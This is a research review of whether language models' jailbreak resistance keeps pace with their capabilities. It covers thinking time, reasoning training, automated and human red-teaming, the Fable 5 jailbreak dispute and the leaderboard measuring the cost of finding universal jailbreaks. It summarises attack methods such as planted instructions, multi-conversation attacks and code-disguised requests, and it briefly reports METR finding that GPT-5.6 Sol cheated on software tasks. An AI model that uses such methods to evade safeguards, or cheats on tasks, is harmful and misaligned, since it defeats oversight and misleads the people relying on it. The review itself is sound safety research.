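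Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on twelve open reasoning models, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of thinking. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the least thinking and 75% with the most. Its prompt explicitly told it to ignore such instructions, so the extra thinking helped it follow a rule it had been given. More thinking did not change how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them however long it thought.

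The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. Longer reasoning contained harmful material more often, and safety scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. They explain this with simple probability. If each token has at least a chance p of being harmful given what came before, the chance that L tokens include a harmful one is at least

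1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. The danger depends on who can read the reasoning, which some developers hide and others publish. Hiding it does not help if the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside tools while reasoning, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer.

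*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identifies tasks unrelated to jailbreaks on which models do worse the longer they think. Larger models don't do worse than smaller ones on most of these tasks, which suggests that adding thinking time and adding scale cause different failures. A model's behaviour after one kind of capability gain may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour after another.

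### The two versions of Kimi K2

The largest reported benefit from thinking is in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025). TEMPEST is an automated attack that holds several conversations with a model at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes its approach when the model refuses. Young tested it on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. It succeeded on 97% of the requests with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and on 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking. The average conversation also grew from 1.6 turns to 17.2.

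One model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote the attacks and graded the answers. A second judge gave the same grade in 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations and rated fewer of the answers harmful. Errors of that size could change the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Young treats the pair as one model with thinking switched off and on, and attributes the gap to the extra thinking. But the study lists them as separate models, one of them a reasoning model. If Moonshot trained them differently, their weights differ as well as their thinking time, and Kimi K2 Thinking may have had additional safety training. Young also warns that the benefit might disappear under attacks aimed at the reasoning, and cites an earlier attack of this kind that cut the refusal rate from 98% to below 2%.

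Across all ten models, the number of parameters did not significantly predict attack success (rank correlation −0.12, p = 0.74). With only ten models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.65 to stand out from chance, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But the results don't support the idea that making a model larger is enough to make it safer.

### Why the two gains have different effects

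Reasoning training on maths or code changes the weights that produce refusals, and nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse. More thinking time doesn't change the weights, so it can only give the model more opportunity to act on what its training has already taught it.

The effect of thinking should depend on what the model learned to do while thinking. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety standards, so more thinking gave it more chance to apply them. The models that Yong and Bach studied had learned to think only to solve problems, and they handled harmful requests the same way. Yin and colleagues found that such models refused more often when their thinking was cut short. Yong and Bach cite earlier work with the same result, and explain that without room to think, a model can't reason its way out of refusing.

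Ri and colleagues give some direct support for this view. They ran each of their four models with thinking on and off, and between 70% and 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Where decisions did change, thinking made the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both, so no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model also gave safe answers more often at higher thinking settings when it had to infer a harmful goal.

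The results also differ because the two groups of studies tested different things. Thinking time helped most clearly on tasks with an explicit rule, often written in the prompt, while reasoning training weakened resistance to harmful requests, where the model had to supply the rule itself. On harmful requests alone, the evidence that thinking time helps is much weaker. It brought a modest gain against human testers and no gain in Wu and colleagues' open models, and Kimi K2's large gain may have another cause.

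### Laboratories that repeat their safety training

Most of the models that stopped refusing harmful requests came from developers who were trying to improve reasoning and included no safety examples in the training data. Large laboratories generally include such examples when they train reasoning models for public release, as OpenAI did with o1. Yong and Bach's figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a commercial model will behave.

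Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models and found mixed results for reasoning models. DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its larger one, were consistently less safe than the originals. But the three safest models were also reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from the Qwen team. The scoring counted harmful material in the reasoning as a failure, which should have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to make safety an explicit goal at every stage of training.

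The open-model results are more relevant to whether safety behaviour survives a capability gain without renewed safety training. They are fairly discouraging, since training on 1,000 harmless examples was enough to remove most of a model's refusals. A good score from a commercial model would not contradict this, because the score may depend on renewed safety training. A laboratory could find out how much it does by testing the model just after reasoning training and again after renewing the safety training. The results also apply directly to anyone who downloads an open model and trains it further without safety data.

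It is less clear how far the finding extends to the most capable models. The largest model Yong and Bach tested had 32 billion parameters, and one with more extensive safety training might lose less of its safety behaviour. The evidence that the loss is easy to repair is encouraging, but it too comes mostly from tests with small models and openly harmful requests. Fu and colleagues' retrained models still fulfilled some harmful goals that were only implied.

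## Comparisons across models of differing capability

Most researchers outside the large laboratories cannot test a commercial model before and after a single change, but they can attack many finished models and check whether the more capable ones are harder to jailbreak. The results conflict. Capability predicted resistance very well in a large study that used AI attackers. It predicted resistance poorly in a public contest with human attackers, and some studies from 2026 found larger models easier to attack.

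### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues had 22 open models attack 29 targets, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety-trained models often decline to attack others, so the researchers first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. They used four automated attacks that imitate human testers, for instance by rewording a request after a refusal, trying persuasion or building up to the request over several turns. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and a request counted as fulfilled if any attempt worked. For each pairing of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack.

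They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The gap is zero when the two models score equally and positive when the attacker scores higher. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

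attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)).

Here k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The typical values were 1.73 for k and −0.79 for b. With these values, an attacker that scores 62%, about as well as the strongest one in the study, would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%. It would succeed on 31% of requests against a target that also scores 62%, and on 5% against a target that scores 85%.

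The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's exam score rose toward 62%, then quickly at higher scores. The target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in that rate (R² = 0.83). A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted the results for the commercial reasoning models fairly well.

The 83% figure excludes four early Meta models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B), which all resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that intensive safety training was responsible, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Excluding these models makes capability look like a better predictor than it was across all 29 targets. Their unusual robustness did not carry over to later, more capable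 Llama models, which followed the general trend.

### A stronger target or an outmatched attacker

The predicted success rate depends on the difference between the two models' scores. It falls when the target improves, and just as much when the tester switches to a weaker attacker. A tester who uses the same attacker for years will therefore probably see attacks fail more often as new models come out, whether or not the models' safety training has improved. In the example above, the predicted rate fell from 68% to 5% as the target's score rose from 40% to 85%. It would have stayed at 31% if the tester had upgraded the attacker each time to match the target.

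The newer target is safer against the old attacker, which matters to anyone who faces only weak attackers. But attackers also improve. Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's average success as an attacker rose almost linearly with its exam score, and they warn that each stronger open model increases the risk to systems already in use.

For this test, b is more informative than the raw success rate because it describes attacks in which the attacker and target are equally capable. If safety behaviour keeps pace with capability, b should not rise from one version of a model to the next. Estimating b for the most capable models requires equally capable attackers, but the commercial reasoning models outscored every attacker in the study, so their resistance to such attackers is an extrapolation.

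Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict how well human testers will do against future models. They treated a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on the exam, for which the typical curve gives a success rate of 49% against a model that scores 85% and 11% against one that scores 95%. The forecast is speculative because an exam score is a crude measure of someone's skill at deceiving a model, and people reuse tricks across requests in ways that the four automated attacks did not. The formula also becomes very sensitive near the top of the scale, where a rise from 95% to 99% counts as much as one from 62% to nearly 90%. New attack methods could also shift the curve. The most effective of the four in the study let attackers succeed against targets further above their own level.

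### The Agent Security Challenge

Capability and robustness were much less closely related when the attackers were human. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a public contest with $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

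The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules. One agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, such as a web page or a log file. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%.

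The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. After one attempt, the models had broken their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After 10 to 100 attempts, most models had done so in nearly all of them.

The organisers compared the models' average vulnerability with their scores on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, to see whether more capable models were more robust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models did slightly better on average, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its resistance did not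 improve to match. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and o3-mini hardly at all.

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison covered the same 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. A moderate benefit from capability is therefore still possible, but the interval excludes a relationship as strong as the one Panfilov and colleagues found, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91.

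R² also measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. Capability could make every model more resistant to jailbreaks and still explain little of the variation if some companies work much harder on safety than others. The UK AI Security Institute believes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mainly on effort and resources, and reports that its experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another released six months earlier. Like Wei and colleagues, it warns that outer safeguards can fail if they don't keep up with the model's capabilities.

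### Model size and training against attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of size and safety training separately. They turned open models into classifiers for simple tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, and tried to make them err by adding short pieces of text to the inputs. The models in their main family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the same example correctly beforehand, so mistakes the model already made were not counted.

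In models without safety training, size had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. On film reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model and under 20% for the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues also tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and found that each larger model was more robust than the last. They think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, and their experiments with adversarial training support this. In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, trains it on the attacks and repeats. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to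 reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

Scale helped safety training generalise to new attacks, but only to those fairly close to the attacks used in training, which added text to the end of the prompt. When the added text was moved slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it was moved to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

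Even with adversarial training, attackers had the advantage. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often at every model size in the study. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Among the three model sizes that had apparently received no adversarial training, the middle one was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

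### Which safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues examined how much safety benchmarks simply measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which served as a single capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The table shows some of the results.

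| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Language puzzles written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Optimised-text jailbreaks | Resistance to computer-generated additions | −0.28 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts collected from users | −0.31 |
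| AI-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts from an attacker model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Avoidance of telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. A company could raise its scores on these simply by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models, however, resisted jailbreaks no better than weaker ones, and perhaps slightly worse. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the correlation for AI-written jailbreaks does.

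Panfilov and colleagues cite these results as agreeing with theirs, but the two sets of results appear to conflict. Ren and colleagues say that their score counts failed attacks, so a negative correlation means that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. It would mean that they were harder to jailbreak if the score counted successful attacks.

More capable models were better at identifying what people consider wrong, as measured by ETHICS, but they were not less sycophantic. Scores on a test of identifying harmful requests are therefore likely to rise with capability, even if models' willingness to refuse those requests doesn't.

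### Larger models in 2026 studies

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models comply more with jailbreaks because they understand them better. Its clearest example is an attack that disguises harmful requests as programming tasks. A judge rated the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.350 and the 70B version averaged 0.688. Both are Meta's standard chat models and include the company's safety training.

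Better understanding is a plausible explanation, but Chua and colleagues did not measure it separately from compliance or competence. They also found that, by the end of a disguised request, the 8B model's internal activations looked much like those for a harmless one, which suggests another reason it did not refuse.

When Chua and colleagues trained the 8B model further on ordinary examples of refusals, its scores on two plain-language attacks fell from 0.470 and 0.655 to below 0.05, but its score on disguised requests rose to 0.455. Their own method, which trains a model to link its internal signs of harm more closely to refusal, reduced the score on disguised requests to 0.290 for the 8B model and 0.242 for the 70B model. The 70B model had been much easier to attack than the 8B model and was now slightly harder, so the effect of size depended on the safety training.

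In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) found the opposite trend with published jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts that can hold different requests. Pal put 400 harmful requests into such templates and sent them to each of twelve models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that readily complied with disguised requests fulfilled only 17.4% of the templated requests, compared with 65.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

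The templates were fixed and already public, so developers could have trained newer models against them. Pal also ran compressed versions of most of the small models on a local machine but accessed the large ones through online services, which may have added filters and used different randomness settings. Some of the apparent benefit of size could come from these differences. Two models departed from the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, fulfilled 25.4% of the requests, while the much larger but older Mixtral 8x7B fulfilled 41.0%.

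*JailBound* (2026) found no steady trend in either direction. In each of the three families of open models it tested, a medium-sized model was more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger ones. This could happen if small models are too weak to follow an attack and large ones are better at refusing it, much as codes of moderate difficulty worked best in bijection learning. Pal also cites an earlier study of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, in which attacks with optimised text succeeded more often as size increased, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

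Chance differences between training runs complicate any comparison that uses one model per size. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained separately with the same recipe were vulnerable to different prompts. Average vulnerability still fell with size, from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.491 at 1 billion. A large difference between sizes can therefore be meaningful, but a small one on a short list of attacks may result from the tester's choice of attacks.

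### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in who carried out the attacks, what kind of attacks they used and how much safety training the models had.

| Study | Attacker | Attack | Effect of greater capability or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | Other AI models | Persuasion and rewording, adapted to the target | Much harder to attack |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 people | Direct messages and planted instructions | Slightly harder, with many exceptions |
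| Howe and colleagues, no safety training | Search programs | Added text | No consistent effect |
| Ren and colleagues | Prompts prepared in advance | Several kinds of jailbreak | No benefit, perhaps slightly easier |
| Chua and colleagues | Prompts prepared in advance | Requests disguised as code | Easier, until further safety training |
| Pal | Published templates | Role-play and similar framing | Much harder within two families |

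The trend that Panfilov and colleagues found is steep partly because their AI attackers had to mislead targets that were often more capable than they were. The contestants in the Agent Security Challenge were probably more resourceful than those attackers, and the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. But according to the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, even a strong human attacker should do noticeably worse as targets improve.

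The kind of attack probably matters more. Most models can already understand a request in ordinary language, so extra capability does little to improve the target's understanding and may help it see through the attacker's story. When the request is disguised as code, extra capability also helps the target work out what the attacker wants and produce it. Planted instructions exploit an agent's difficulty in telling its user's wishes apart from other text it reads, and the abilities that improve a science exam score may not help much with that.

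Safety investment can outweigh both. The early Llama models were less capable than many others but much harder to attack, and further training reversed the order of the two Llama 3.1 models in the study by Chua and colleagues. Differences in safety investment may also explain why size did not predict robustness in Young's TEMPEST experiment, which compared models from many developers.

The most consistent pattern across these results is that more capable models resist familiar, plain-language attacks better, especially from weaker attackers, but can do worse when an attack depends on a skill they have recently gained. The results are strong evidence that robustness doesn't come automatically with capability, but they don't support the claim that capability always makes models easier to jailbreak.

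Two models with the same jailbreak success rate can also differ in how dangerous they are, because each successful jailbreak of the stronger model gives the attacker more capable help. Zhu and colleagues found that even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with the maximum thinking allowance scored higher on all five of their science tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

### Correlations and the effect of improving one model

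Even a perfect correlation across companies would not show what happens when one company's model becomes more capable. Suppose company A's new model scores 50% on an exam, up from 40%, and its attack success rate rises from 50% to 55%. Company B's exam score rises from 70% to 80%, and its attack success rate from 10% to 15%. Across all four models, capability correlates strongly with resistance, yet each company's model became easier to attack as it improved. Company B's models were much harder to attack from the start, perhaps because it spent more on safety.

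More generally, suppose the log-odds of a successful attack change by β for each unit of capability and by γ for each unit of safety work. If companies do d more units of safety work for each extra unit of capability, the slope on a graph of their models will be

observed slope = β + γ × d.

With invented values of 0.2 for β, −1 for γ and 0.5 for d, the observed slope is −0.3. On the graph, capability appears to make models safer, although by itself it makes them easier to attack. If companies with the most capable models neglected safety instead, d would be negative, and capability could make models safer without the graph showing it.

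Researchers could correct for differences in safety work between models if they knew how much had gone into each one. Panfilov and colleagues considered measuring it by the computation spent on safety training, but companies rarely disclose that figure. Comparing models within one family removes only some of the differences.

A graph of released models cannot show whether old safety training would have survived a capability gain on its own, because companies normally renew that training before each release.

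## Red-teaming of successive public releases

Commercial AI systems usually have outer safeguards that check users' messages and can block the model's answers. Outside testers tend to attack the whole system, and they have found that the best-defended systems are now much harder to break than earlier, less capable ones. But progress has been uneven, and much of it comes from the outer safeguards, which makes it weaker evidence that the models' own refusals have survived gains in capability.

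### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, and the attack worked on 98% of requests. The newer system took more than seven hours to break and required a new attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

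The attack success rate hardly changed, although the effort required rose about fortyfold. When testers always succeed in the end, effort is a more informative measure than the final success rate. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Davies (2025) still calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work. Testers spent the 10 minutes applying a known attack and the seven hours inventing one, so the older system might have looked stronger if nobody had published its weakness. The institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made them. However, Davies reports that his team devises more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so the newer system may have faced a more skilled attacker. If so, the comparison understates its improvement.

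The institute also made three comparisons that didn't depend on release date:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

The second row is the most useful for separating capability from effort, because it involves only one model, so capability was the same in both cases. Breaking the model's defences took 30 times as long when the requests were biological. The institute says this is because companies have concentrated on biological misuse and some monitors cover only one category of request. It adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a developer can block more requests without annoying honest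 users. Effort may therefore not explain the whole difference.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download. Someone who has them can cheaply train away the model's refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people already have.

These differences support the institute's view that effort explains most of the gains. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse on their own. In the Agent Security Challenge, more capable models were only slightly more robust (the R² of about 0.1 given earlier), and that trend is far smaller than a fortyfold change. The institute attributes the gains to new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, so it is unclear from its results how much of the improvement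 lies in the models themselves.

The institute also warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. An attacker might talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't read. This is plausible because, in the experiments with encoded requests, Claude Opus 4.5 could read some codes that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

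A dispute in June 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree whether a system's safeguards have failed. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong outer safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

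SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker had announced a jailbreak almost at once and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said, contrary to Anthropic, that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either form of the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Moon reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) for the news site Engadget. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Center for AI Safety's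 newsletter issue *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also names Amazon's discovery as the reported trigger.

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argues that Amazon's method got through only requests in that margin. When it tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all, including Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker would have gained little from using Fable 5. But the safeguards had let through something they were meant to block. Most of the public evidence that this did no harm comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its model back on sale. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards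 and found them extremely strong.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If a tester had applied only Amazon's technique before and after the repair, the system would have looked much safer, but Anthropic describes no change to the model itself. The improvement it reports came from a separate AI system trained to catch that particular behaviour, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how well that system would catch a different technique.

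A jailbreak's severity also cannot serve as the score in a survival test, because it can fall while the model's behaviour stays the same. In the rating scale that Anthropic has proposed with its partners, severity depends partly on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools. The scale's example is an imaginary model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it.

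### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, included it in a comparison of the flagship models of four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the attacks on these models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half were plainly harmful in intent. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

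The attacks combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a few requests and tested only the promising ones in full. They used the results of the random search to estimate how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

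| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber area alone would cost only $24. It cautions that its prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with one particular set of tools, not what the market would charge, and that someone with more skill might pay much less. Expertise made a large difference, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

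Cost has an advantage over expert time as a measure, because another tester could repeat the same random search without the same expert. It also shows differences that a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" would hide. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, but the estimated cost of breaking Gemini was nearly five times as high.

The $14,000 figures are lower limits, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak from which to calculate a cost. Their techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 random combinations they tested were representative, finding no universal jailbreak among them makes it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many could still exist.

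The tests also left out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues considered too expensive to run across so many requests, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. It tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining failures, while fixed disguises almost never worked. FAR.AI's comparison therefore omitted the kind of attack most likely to succeed against Fable 5.

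The automated judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. On 600 human-labelled answers, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. By the earlier formula for recorded rates, a jailbreak that worked on every request would be expected to score only 76.4%, and a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score about 67%. The judge probably catches clear successes more often than these averages suggest, since it recorded universal jailbreaks in biology against an older Grok model. Still, a count of zero universal jailbreaks is compatible with attacks that often work.

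Timm and colleagues also tested the previous models from three of the companies, which gives a small test of whether each company's jailbreak resistance survived the move to a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies' systems pass, but this test could not have detected an improvement, or a decline too small to produce a universal jailbreak.

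The comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 is more informative because the test found weaknesses in both. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found a similar number or more against Grok 4.5, and random search found more against it overall. A single verdict on whether Grok's safety behaviour survived would hide this difference between areas. An improvement only in biology fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that companies defend this area most heavily.

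FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If so, Grok and Gemini were easier to break because their developers had done less to protect them, and those developers could close most of the gap without further research. But good results against jailbreaks don't rule out other misconduct. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating on software tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model in the same setting.

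### The model and the system around it

FAR.AI attacked all these models through their developers' own services, so its results cover the outer safeguards as well as the trained refusals. For a given attack, the success rates are related by

A(system) = A(model) × m,

where A(model) is the share of harmful requests that the model would fulfil with its outer safeguards switched off, and m is the share of those that the safeguards fail to block.

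Suppose an old model would fulfil 10% of requests and its safeguards let through 20% of those, so the system's attack success rate is 2%. A more capable successor would fulfil 80%, but its improved safeguards let through only 2% of those, so the system's rate falls to 1.6%. In this hypothetical case, the system as a whole passes a survival test even though most of the model's own refusals have gone.

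The two factors can also get worse together. A disguise that gets a request past a model's refusals may also hide it from the monitor, so a tester can't measure m with openly harmful requests and assume it will stay the same under attack.

OpenAI has published results from running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on its models without their production safeguards. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model refused to give unsafe help.

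| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Without its surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe help in response to about 94% of OpenAI's high-risk biology prompts. FAR.AI tested the same model in public use, with the safeguards in place, and found no universal jailbreak in biology or any other area. The 94% is not an estimate of how the model without safeguards would do against FAR.AI's attacks, because the two tests used different attacks, and attacker models had written OpenAI's prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. But since the model failed so often without the safeguards, they probably account for much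 of its good result in FAR.AI's test.

OpenAI's account of its own work is consistent with this. In a post published shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it had greatly strengthened the system around GPT-5.6, partly by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI said it put more work into the model itself.

A test of the whole system can therefore mislead in cases like the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either, and OpenAI reports that its outer safeguards improved. The models' own refusals changed little in three of the five categories, seemed to improve for severe violence and roughly halved for high-risk biology. The drop in biology is slightly larger than the margins of error would explain. It could reflect a real loss, or it could have arisen because the attackers aimed more of their prompts at GPT-5.6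 Sol than at GPT-5.5.

Astra's much higher scores don't show that older safety training carried over, because Astra had new training against jailbreaks and was tested on prompts aimed at its predecessors. Astra might also have learned only to recognise attacks from its training. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by taking half the prompts in each category from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training examples.

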